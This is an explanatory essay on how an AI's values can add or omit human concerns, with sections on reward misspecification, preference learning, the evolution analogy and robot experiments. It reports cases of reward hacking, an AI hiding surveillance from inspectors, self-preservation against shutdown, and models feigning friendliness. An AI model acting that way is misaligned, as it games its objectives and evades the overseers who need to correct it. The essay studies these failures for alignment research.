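# Added and omitted concerns: two ways an AI's values can differ from human values

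## What it means for an AI to add or omit a concern

An AI system that makes choices on people's behalf has, in effect, a set of concerns, which are things it cares about for their own sake, so that its choices change when those things change. AI alignment research tries to make those concerns match human ones. They can differ in two ways. An added concern is something the AI cares about for its own sake but humans do not. An omitted concern is something humans care about that has no weight in the AI's choices.

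Suppose a company has an AI run a care home day to day. The AI draws up the staff rota, decides where the cameras go and advises the doctors. In one version, it cares about everything the families care about, and also about residents' smiles for their own sake. People like to see a smile because it usually means that someone is content, but this AI values the smile in addition to the contentment. It sends the most cheerful carers to residents who smile easily, and away from a grieving man who won't smile whatever anyone does. It would also favour a drug that made residents smile without improving their mood.

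In another version, the AI has no odd interest in smiles, but it gives no weight to privacy. It puts a camera in every bathroom so that staff can reach a fallen resident a few seconds sooner. The AI may understand privacy well, but privacy does not affect its choices. It is not opposed to privacy either, so it has no reason to install a camera that would bring no gain.

### The two errors defined

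We can describe a possible state of the world by a list of attributes *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, such as how healthy the residents are, how much privacy they have, and how often they smile. Humans assign that state a value *U*, and the AI assigns it a value *V*. An attribute counts for *U* if changing it alone can change *U*, and likewise for *V*. An added concern is an attribute that counts for *V* but not for *U*, and an omitted concern is one that counts for *U* but not for *V*.

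The words "in this attribute alone" are needed because attributes can vary together. Smiles and contentment rise and fall together, so humans will nearly always prefer the world with more smiles. To find out whether they care about smiles themselves, one has to add a smile while holding contentment fixed. The philosophers Hedden and Muñoz draw the same line in *Dimensions of Value*, where they define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, to which overall value responds. Something that merely goes along with a dimension does not qualify. If a good latte needs a certain ratio of milk to coffee, they point out, closeness to that ratio is a dimension of the latte's goodness, but the ratio itself is not, since more milk is sometimes better and sometimes worse.

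In the simplest case, both values are weighted sums, *U* = Σ *u*ᵢ*a*ᵢ and *V* = Σ *v*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, and one can find the errors by comparing the weights. Besides added and omitted concerns, there are then two other kinds of error. A misweighted concern is one that humans and the AI share but weight differently. A reversed sign means that the AI counts as bad what humans count as good, or the other way round.

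| Error | Human weight *u*ᵢ | AI's weight *v*ᵢ | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added concern | zero | not zero | Smiles count for their own sake |
| Omitted concern | not zero | zero | Privacy counts for nothing |
| Misweighted concern | not zero | same sign, wrong relative size | Safety counts ten times too much against comfort |
| Reversed sign | not zero | opposite sign | Family visits count as a cost |

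Doubling all of the AI's weights would change none of its choices, so a concern can be misweighted only relative to the others.

Robotics has a close precedent for the first two rows. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) propose that a robot's representation of a task should capture every aspect that matters to the human and no irrelevant ones. They score a representation by how accurately the human's representation can be recovered from it, minus a penalty that grows with the number of dimensions it uses. This does not match added and omitted concerns exactly, because a representation determines what a robot can take into account, while its values determine how much weight each thing gets. A robot with no feature for privacy cannot give privacy any weight, but a robot with an unnecessary feature for smiles may still learn to ignore it.

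In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for simulated tasks. A proxy is a measurable stand-in that a system optimizes in place of what people want. One proxy for traffic control penalized lane changes too lightly, which is misweighting. A proxy for setting pandemic restrictions balanced public health against the economy but omitted political cost, and larger controllers trained on it imposed restrictions before the public could see much sign of infection. A proxy for the video game Riverraid added a penalty for shooting that was not in the true objective.

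Pan and colleagues classify both the missing political cost and the extra shooting penalty as "ontological" errors, in which the proxy and the true objective use different criteria for the same concept. One of their traffic cases shows the appeal of grouping them, because replacing one criterion with another, as it does, both omits a concern and adds one. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small models let a car merge onto the highway from a ramp. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

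Learning can produce a reversed sign. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot arm whose learned score went up as the gap between hand and target grew along one axis.

### Ends and means

The definitions use the phrase "for its own sake", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* also uses to characterize intrinsic value. AI researchers usually express this idea in terms of goals. A terminal goal is an end in itself, and an instrumental goal is a means to some other goal.

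Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with someone whose sister has pneumonia. Let the outcome "sister lives" have utility 1 and "sister dies" utility 0, and suppose she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome times its probability given that action, summed over the outcomes:

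$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O \mid A)$$

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.3 for not giving it, so the sibling fights to get it. Yet penicillin appears nowhere in the utility function. Its value comes entirely from the probabilities, which represent the sibling's beliefs about what leads to what. If the sibling became convinced that the injection would kill the patient, they would want just as strongly to keep it away.

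An AI can therefore protect something, even when that means giving something up, without caring about it. Suppose the second care-home AI learns that inspectors close homes with cameras in the bathrooms, so it takes the cameras down. Residents get their privacy back, but privacy remains an omitted concern, and the AI will install a new camera if it finds one that no inspector can detect.

The same reasoning applies to concerns that an AI only seems to have added. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent which places no intrinsic value on its own survival would still protect itself under a fairly wide range of conditions, because it has to survive to pursue what it does value. An AI that resists being switched off may or may not, then, have an added concern for its own survival. To find out, one has to find or build a situation in which survival no longer serves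 the AI's other goals, and see whether it still tries to survive.

Bostrom also imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. That AI has one added concern and omits every human one. The interesting comparisons are between less extreme cases, in which an AI gets most human values right.

### Where an AI's concerns come from

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). A measure can track a goal well under ordinary conditions, but optimizing hard for the measure leads to conditions where it no longer tracks the goal.

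The training of language models gives the law many opportunities to apply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of human writing. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. When asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, one large pretrained model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, treaties and calendar trivia. Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant.

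Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually a penalty also keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started, because the score is only a proxy for what people prefer.

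The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer *A* has score *r*(*A*) and answer *B* has score *r*(*B*), the formula gives the chance that a person prefers *A* as a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

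Since only differences between scores matter, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of features and both answers in every pair respect privacy equally, the privacy terms cancel. The comparisons then contain no information about how much weight privacy should get, so the score can omit that concern. If the answers people preferred also happened to be longer, a weight on length will help explain the choices, whether or not anyone wanted length, so the score can add a concern for length.

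*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses the second possibility as an equation for an answer's score, *r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*, where *q* is how acceptable the answer truly is, *s* is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the score is aligned. The *s* term is purely an added concern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines misspecification more broadly, as any failure of a reward to rank outcomes in the order that the true objective would. This definition covers additions, omissions and wrong weights.

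The score can also go wrong in a subtler way, by treating means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream would please her more. Her choice looks the same either way. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge each step by where it will lead, but the fitting method assumes they judge the step itself, then with enough comparisons of single steps the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. A state that is only a means to something good therefore scores as if it were good in itself.

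How much damage this does depends on the environment, and Marklund and colleagues construct one with three states where it does the most possible. An ordinary state gives no reward, a means loses the agent one point per step, and an end gives a large reward *M*. An attempt to move from the ordinary state to the means succeeds only with a small probability at each step. The agent can go straight from the means to the end, and then it drops back to the ordinary state. Suppose *M* is 1,000 and the probability is one in a hundred. An agent that always moves on completes a round in 102 steps on average and earns 999 points, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the learned score wrongly awards 50 points, a twentieth of *M*, for each step at the means. By that score, a round is worth about 10.3 per step, while staying at the means is worth 50. The agent therefore stays there for good and truly earns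 minus one per step, the worst result available.

Strictly speaking, this is a reversed sign, because the true reward for the means is slightly negative. If people had been indifferent to the means, it would have been an added concern, and the agent would still have stood still. The theorem behind the example covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily linger in a useful but unrewarding one.

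Training recipes have grown since the classic sequence. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, with a growing share of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the underlying model, and reinforcement learning's share has risen sharply since. Human preferences are still part of training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes pretraining and then "substantial post-training" toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

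Even a correct score would not guarantee that an AI learns the right concerns. Tien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained on the correct reward still failed in new surroundings, because they had learned to follow something that merely accompanied the reward during training. So a concern can be added or omitted both when developers fit the score and when the model learns from it.

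### Three open questions

Whether training tends to add concerns or omit them affects where a developer should look. Someone auditing the care-home AI for an added concern would watch for things it goes out of its way to produce, but its missing concern for privacy would show only in situations where privacy was at stake.

A slight added concern for smiles and a missing concern for privacy might both be tolerable in an AI that only suggests rotas. It is unclear which would do more harm in a capable system that optimizes hard and can reshape the whole home, or much more, around what it values.

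The distinction between adding a concern and omitting one may not be objective, because it depends on how one divides the world into attributes, and an AI may not divide it as people do.

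## Human evolution: sweetness, contraception and the missing wish for genetic fitness

AI researchers have long argued about whether we can learn anything about training an AI from how natural selection shaped human minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely heavily on the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

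In this comparison, humans take the place of the AI. *U* is inclusive genetic fitness, the standard by which some of our ancestors' genes spread and others died out, and *V* is what people now care about. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly how successfully an individual's genes reach the next generation, through the individual's own children and through relatives who carry the same genes. Natural selection produced both kinds of error in humans. Hardly anyone wants to maximize fitness, which is a very large omission, and people have a great many added concerns, such as sweet food, sex, friendship and beauty, which they care about for their own sake.

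### Why a taste was easier to build than a concept

Selection doesn't require animals to understand it or to have a goal. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, describes two kinds of moth, one that leaves three surviving offspring on average and one that leaves four. If they start out equally common, the second kind makes up almost 90 percent of the population after seven generations. A gene spreads if it leads to more copies of itself, however it does so.

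Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, also selects for results regardless of how the network gets them. It repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal numbers in whatever direction improves the score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution and gradient descent therefore tend to settle on whatever mechanism is easiest to reach and improves results right away.

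*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses the squirrel as its main illustration. A squirrel could in principle hoard nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes. It would need to understand that winter is coming, that food will be scarce, and that it must eat to survive long enough to mate. But the ancestors of squirrels had to get through the winter long before any of them had a brain capable of such planning. A slight urge to hide nuts helped at once, so the urge spread.

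An animal's urge is a crude substitute for a plan. A few studies suggest that squirrels leave more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide unrecovered, mostly, it seems, because they forget where they put them. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain human appetites in the same way. For our ancestors to want nutrition itself, their genes would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of how healthy foods look and taste, and a connection from that knowledge to desire. Building a sugar receptor and connecting it to an existing reward system was much easier. Sweetness was correlated with calories, which were correlated with having children. Yudkowsky and Soares call the resulting desires "brittle proxies of proxies" and suspect that chatbots' tendency to flatter users has a similar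 origin.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more speculative account of empathy. On this account, early primates needed to predict one another, and the most readily available model of another primate's brain was their own. Imagining another's state also affected their own feelings, which would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly trace friendship to the need for allies and romantic love to mating patterns. They call the account a guess and expect the real history to be more complicated. An added concern is an error only relative to the standard used for comparison, and they say these by-products are what makes human life worth defending.

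People might still value such things only as a means to having children, rather than for their own sake. Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that better serves the same evolutionary purposes, such as finding safe places with plenty of food. The offer also includes exactly enough extra attractiveness to make up for potential partners finding you duller. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares says he would refuse and thinks most readers would too.

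Few evolutionary psychologists would find this surprising. A commenter on Soares's essay credits Leda Cosmides and John Tooby with replacing the idea that animals maximize fitness in the late 1980s. On their account, animals have separate adaptations for food, mates, territory and kin, which correlated with fitness in the past.

### Sugar, sucralose and contraception

Technology has separated several pleasures from the benefits that used to come with them, which makes it easier to see whether people wanted the pleasures or the benefits.

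For our ancestors, sweetness came with useful energy, in fruit or honey. Refined sugar still supplies energy, but so much that eating more of it often does harm. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person who ate only the tastiest foods available today would find it harder to attract a mate and have children. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is intensely sweet but provides practically no calories. If people valued sweetness only as a sign of energy, knowing that a drink had almost no calories would put them off, but many people choose diet drinks for that reason.

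Contraception similarly lets people have the pleasure of sex without the pregnancy. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that births per woman in the most industrialized regions fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023, even though people there have had more food and better medicine than any of their ancestors.

Falling birth rates are weaker evidence than they look, though, because parents might have fewer children in order to do more for each one. Sperm banks provide a cleaner test, because donating takes little time and can produce many children whom somebody else will raise. A man who gave genetic fitness even moderate weight should be willing to pay to donate, but Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the banks have to pay donors.

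Sotala thinks contraception is a poor example for another reason. People limited their families long before modern methods existed, by infanticide or neglect if nothing else. Foragers have had smaller families than farmers, since children are a burden to foragers but an asset to farmers. In his view, selection gave humans separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, along with a tendency to weigh these desires against their circumstances. Contraception makes it easier for people to act on what they decide.

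Sotala's point is that evolution gave people a desire for children as well as for sex, so condoms did not cut the only link between human desires and reproduction. But wanting children is different from wanting copies of one's genes, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer a thought experiment to separate the two. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, which prevents every illness and extends healthy life without changing the child's personality. They expect that parents would hesitate at first, but that almost all would accept the treatment once it had been shown to work. If they are right, even parental love is an added concern that has so far been correlated with genetic fitness. The prediction concerns a technology that does not exist, so it deserves less weight than the behaviour of sperm donors.

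### Do humans serve fitness anyway?

Some writers think the comparison should make us more hopeful. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that we should judge the outcome by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1 on this measure, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell also says that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became clever and then died out, and as far as he knows there are none. He adds that some people do seem to aim at something like fitness, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines.

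The researcher Katja Grace argues more broadly that natural selection favours anything that tends to keep existing, not only genes. She thinks humanity has a fair chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, which would be a remarkable success for creatures driven by ancient urges.

Critics reply that Cannell has chosen the wrong measure of success. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, even if the species suffers. A commenter on Cannell's essay describes a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes every member of the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread to the whole population, even if the species then dies out. Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*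 (2023) argues that much of the dispute arises because one side compares individual people with selection for their own genes, while Cannell compares humanity as a whole with evolution in general.

But even if everyone accepted Cannell's score, it would not settle whether humans care about fitness. A species can multiply without valuing copies of its genes, just as a person can get penicillin to a sick sister without valuing penicillin for its own sake. The same problem applies to Grace's galaxies, because surviving and spreading would help with almost any goal. Good results show that acting on human concerns has also promoted fitness so far. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what happens when people gain the power to pursue those concerns without promoting fitness.

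The evidence on that question is mixed so far. Another commenter on Cannell's essay puts world fertility at 2.3 births per woman, still above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and expects families with more children to replace those with fewer. Natural selection would then correct the drift, perhaps by making people more eager for children. But this would take many generations, and new technology arrives much faster.

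Soares separates two claims that people often conflate. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans do not maximize genetic fitness. The second, which he admits is more debatable, is that the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness. Such an AI might value something that accompanied human happiness during training, and later find a way to get it without the happiness, much as people use contraception to have sex without having children. Soares calls an AI's ways of doing this "goodness-condoms".

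### Does AI training resemble evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks evolution tells us roughly nothing about how hard it is to align an AI. He compares the genome to an AI's training code, since each sets up a learning process. He compares the connections between a person's brain cells to the AI's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, since both store what has been learned. Training by gradient descent changes the weights directly, but natural selection acts on the genome, so evolution could influence people's values only by building reward circuits in advance, which then responded to whatever each person came across. Those circuits could not attach a reward to the idea of genetic fitness, because none of our ancestors had the idea.

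Pope also disputes the standard account of ice cream, in which evolution trained humans on fruit, honey and meat, and the trained humans then went wrong when they met something sweeter and fattier. Pope argues that nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. A modern child eats ice cream, the child's reward circuits respond, and the child wants more, as we should expect of a learner that has just been rewarded. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection could not discourage the taste for it. AI developers, by contrast, can look at what their system does and stop rewarding the wrong things.

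This is a good reason not to treat a modern human as a trained AI released into a new environment. As a remedy, it depends on developers recognizing when they are rewarding the wrong things. Pope acknowledges that this may not be easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. For example, a reward model may have learned to score long answers higher.

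His explanation of the missing wish for fitness is also incomplete. People must have understood what a grandchild was long before anyone thought of genes. A strong desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have served fitness well, yet most people who want grandchildren are content with a few. The lack of a concept of genetic fitness can explain why nobody wanted fitness itself, but not why people didn't evolve a desire closer to it, based on concepts they already had.

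Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a critique of the book shortly before joining Anthropic, notes that pretraining on human text requires a language model to learn early what people mean by helpfulness and honesty. He grants that knowing a concept is not the same as caring about it, but says that having it so early makes the model's motivations more likely to form around it. Humans, by contrast, developed the concept of genetic fitness only recently, after their desires had formed.

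In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. In the same way, a model can learn to predict and imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. They think gradient descent is less likely than natural selection to produce real friendliness. The genetic design of a human had to fit into about three billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and with so little room, the simplest way to achieve that was to make them good friends. Gradient descent directly adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, which leaves room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns. A network can therefore seem friendly in every situation it meets in training without anything like friendship behind it.

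The same capacity can support the opposite conclusion. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay written in reply to the book, argues that a genome could hardly encode an idea as complex as "what people would want from an ideal companion", whereas language models learn such ideas easily and training can connect them to behaviour. Both arguments seem sound but limited. A large network has room for both the intended concept and a large collection of tricks that imitate it, and which of them training finds depends on which is easier to learn from the data. The history of the human genome doesn't show which that is.

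Carlsmith shares some of the worry and finds it plausible that the motivations of AIs built with current methods will remain strange in important ways. He mainly disagrees about how much that matters. An AI that people trusted to reshape the world without correction would need almost exactly the right values. But he argues that an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power could be safe even with odd values, just as an image classifier can be reliable without sorting every picture as a person would.

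### Breeding dogs

AI training differs from natural selection in that developers choose what to reward. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, regards this as the most important difference, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he proposes animal breeding as a closer comparison. If humans were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects that they would very likely have those traits across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He calls this conclusion "much more tentative" than the one people draw from natural selection.

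Dogs give the idea some support. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and they release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see a human face. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and those that do were mostly bred for aggression.

Yet the essay leaves open whether a superintelligent dog would be safe. It might replace its owners with superhumanly good ones, who played more and never left for work. In this case the breeding has worked as intended, and the dog does love having an owner. But it may love anything that fills the role of an owner, and give no weight to the particular people who used to fill it. It would then have an added concern for ideal companions and an omitted concern for us, and nobody could have detected this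 from its behavior as an ordinary dog.

Breeding can also change traits that the breeder is not selecting for. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Tigers are bright orange, which hides them well enough because deer and other prey have trouble telling orange from green. Natural selection acted only on what the prey could see. If developers likewise cannot see some flaws in an AI's behaviour, training will not correct those flaws.

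A breeder also cannot observe an animal in a situation that nobody can stage. It is easy to test how a dog behaves in the kitchen, but nobody can test how a person would behave as ruler of the galaxy, because the person would not believe the test was real. Christiano proposes breeding continuously, with checks as abilities grow, so that each new situation differs less from those already tested. This works only if the power to act alone also arrives gradually.

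### From unpredictable wants to a worthless future

The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of this history but objects to what Yudkowsky and Soares infer from it. He takes them to argue that no one could have predicted from our ancestors' training that humans would like ice cream or sucralose. Likewise, they argue in his reading, we cannot predict what an AI will want once it is powerful, and most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us. He quotes their warning in the book about an AI "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience".

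In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson objects that this argument proves too much. Our descendants will also change, through selection and culture, in ways we cannot foresee, so by the same reasoning they would lose everything of value and kill anyone weaker than themselves. Hanson also doubts that joy and happiness are as rare among possible minds as the book implies, that we can learn nothing from an AI's training about what it will later want, and that all our influence has to come at the start.

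A commenter on the review replies by comparing values to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to the blueprint will wreck one, but a competent engineer can improve the design. The commenter argues that good values can likewise survive in our descendants because people who have those values try to pass them on.

The reply explains why Yudkowsky and Soares can be less worried about grandchildren than about AI. But it applies to AI only if training is more like random changes than engineering, which Pope and Christiano dispute. *Human Values Are Contingent* gives culture a large part in forming human values, contrary to Hanson's suspicion that Yudkowsky and Soares see culture as minor next to DNA. For example, it credits Christian beliefs about equal souls with helping to end most slavery. But it denies that the same upbringing would have had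 the same effect on a different kind of brain.

Hanson's doubt about prediction seems the strongest of the three. Someone who knew that the human tongue has a sugar receptor wired to reward could have predicted that people would like something sweeter than fruit, even if they could not have guessed the recipe for ice cream. And even if we could not predict which concerns an AI would add, we could not infer from that which human concerns it would omit. An AI could have a dozen unforeseeable concerns and also care about human happiness, just as humans ended up wanting both sweetness and children.

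### What a single history can support

Our ancestors' added concerns arose because easily detected signs, such as a sweet taste, correlated with reproductive success. These concerns did little harm to fitness while the signs were hard to get without the benefits they indicated, so an observer 50,000 years ago would have had trouble telling a desire for sweetness from a desire for nutrition. An AI's added concerns could likewise do little harm and be hard to distinguish from the intended ones while its abilities are still limited.

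The lack of a concept does not fully explain why humans don't value genetic fitness. Biologists have understood fitness for decades, and learning about it did not make them want it. People already had other concerns when they learned the concept, and they judged it by those. The human precedent therefore fits an AI better if it acquires other drives before it understands what its developers wanted. It gives less reason to predict that honesty will be left out if the model learns what honesty is before its motivations take shape, as Carlsmith expects.

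It is also unclear what *U* is. Sotala argues that selection had no fixed target. It favoured light-coloured moths, then dark ones when soot blackened English cities, then light ones again, and fitness measures only how strongly a trait is being favoured at the time. If the targets were traits such as caring for one's children, humans have kept them rather well, and an AI trained steadily toward one target might do even better. Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but this does not reassure him, because an AI might consider human wishes just as incoherent. Unlike evolution, developers can state what they intend before training begins and compare the result with that.

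Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing over a very long time and produce capable minds that care about other things. It does not show how often this happens. Squirrels and beavers are also examples of crude drives, but they come from the same kind of process and share our ancestry. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that if evolution were run again from the jellyfish stage, it would almost certainly not produce the same values. If so, the particular concerns that humans gained and missed are a poor guide to those of an AI, whether one hopes that the AI will be kind or fears that it won't. To estimate how likely each error is, researchers need repeatable training runs with a target chosen in advance.

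## Robots that learned rewards from preferences: both errors in one experiment

Researchers can do such runs with simulated robots because they can write down the true reward in advance and compare it with what the robot learns. In 2022, Tien and colleagues used simulated robots in an early controlled study of learning from preferences. One robot arm had to reach a target with its tip, another had to feed a patient with a spoon, and a third had to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

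For each task, Tien and colleagues took a robot that already performed well and made it act at random for anywhere from none to all of the time, which gave them 324 runs of uneven quality. They used the true reward, not human judges, to pick the better run in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. Using the Bradley-Terry formula, they trained a small neural network on those choices to score behaviour. They then trained one robot by reinforcement learning on the learned score and another on the true reward. Real people would have made mistakes and disagreed with one another, so this was an easy version of the problem.

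The learned scores did well on 1,770 new pairs, but the robots that practised on them did badly.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success after practice on the learned score | Success after practice on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failure here came from the learned score itself rather than from poor training on a good score. In the reaching task, the learned score gave the failing robot 45 points and the competent one about 3, while the true reward ranked them the other way round. More data raised the success rate in feeding from 6 percent with 780 pairs to 60 percent with all 52,326, but in reaching it rose only from 4 to 10 percent.

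### Speed as an added concern

The first arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. The true reward depended only on the distance between tip and target and on how much force the joints used. But in the training runs, speed had a slight positive correlation with reward, and the learned score gave speed a small positive weight, making speed an added concern.

The weight hardly mattered for ranking the training runs, since no arm in them spun like that. But during practice the arm could move far faster than any arm in those runs, and at such speeds even a small weight counted for more than the distance to the target. The same score correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, as long as the folded arm was not spinning.

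The arm did much better when Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. The more of these inputs they left in, the worse it did. They also tried a penalty for straying from the training runs, which made the problem worse, and fifty rounds of new comparisons based on the robot's latest behaviour, which didn't fix it.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, reproduced the error in a simple grid world where an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and end there, calm water is a good sign of success, so a learned score may reward it, even though the agent can get calm water by standing still anywhere. Chen and colleagues repeated each training run five times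 from different random starting points. The system learned the goal in some runs and calm water in others, so whether a system adds a concern can depend partly on luck. A similar correlation with reward later led a deployed language model to keep mentioning goblins.

### Feeding a patient without seeing the food

Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when a reward model cannot observe something that matters. In the feeding task, they hid the food from the reward model, although the preferences it learned from still depended on the food. Success fell from 97 percent to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled what was on it. (With a full view, the main comparison had given a success rate of only 60 percent, so the size of the drop depends on the set-up, but 4 percent is very low against either figure.)

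The robot failed because the learned reward omitted the concern about spilling, not because the robot had no information about the food. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99 percent of the time when it practised on the true reward. That reward deducted points for every spill, so the robot learned to carry the spoon carefully without observing the food.

With the food hidden, the reward model also put more weight on one of the robot's joint angles and on two components of its movements. Tien and colleagues describe all three as irrelevant to the true reward. That is clearly right for the joint angle but less clear for the movements, because the true reward does penalize large movements, though it doesn't favor any direction. The model also gave extra weight to part of the distance between spoon and mouth, which is a real concern. So hiding one real concern led the model to add at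 least one irrelevant concern and to misweight another real one.

It is harder to tell which of these errors made the robot spill the food. A robot scored only on distance to the mouth would have no reason to keep the spoon level, even if joint angles carried no weight. Separating the two errors would require an experiment that both hides the food and removes the irrelevant inputs.

The omission showed up more clearly in the training data than the other faults did. Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned score was from the true reward, where zero means that both reward the same behaviour. On the training runs, the distance was 0.68 for the score that lacked the food and 0.17 for the one with a full view. For the other faults they studied, closeness on the training runs poorly predicted how the robot would behave. Calculating this distance requires the true reward, however, and a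 developer who has that has little need for a learned one.

### How an omission produces an addition

A standard result in statistics explains why the model turned to irrelevant features. Let *x* be a real concern that the model can observe, *h* a real concern hidden from it, and *z* an irrelevant feature that it can observe. The true value is

$$U = bx + gh$$

and *z* has no weight in it. In the training data, though, the hidden concern may vary along with the things the model can observe:

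$$h = cx + dz + e$$

Here *d* is the slope of *h* on *z* when *x* stays the same, and *e* is the part of *h* that *x* and *z* cannot predict. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$U = (b + gc)\,x + gd\,z + ge$$

A model given only *x* and *z* cannot account for *e*, so its best linear fit gives the irrelevant feature a weight of *gd*.

Suppose the food has a weight of *g* = 1 and, in the training runs, each extra unit of joint angle went with 0.6 more units of food on the spoon, so *d* = 0.6. The joint angle then gets a weight of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, although its true weight is zero. A robot that turns the joint ten units further gains 6 points, even if all the food lands on the floor.

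The term *gc* is the extra weight on the visible real concern, much as the feeding model gave extra weight to part of the distance. If *d* is zero, the model omits the hidden concern without adding anything. If the model can observe *h*, the best fit gives *h* its proper weight and *z* none. More runs of the same kind will not help, because the slope is a real pattern in those runs, not an accident of a small sample.

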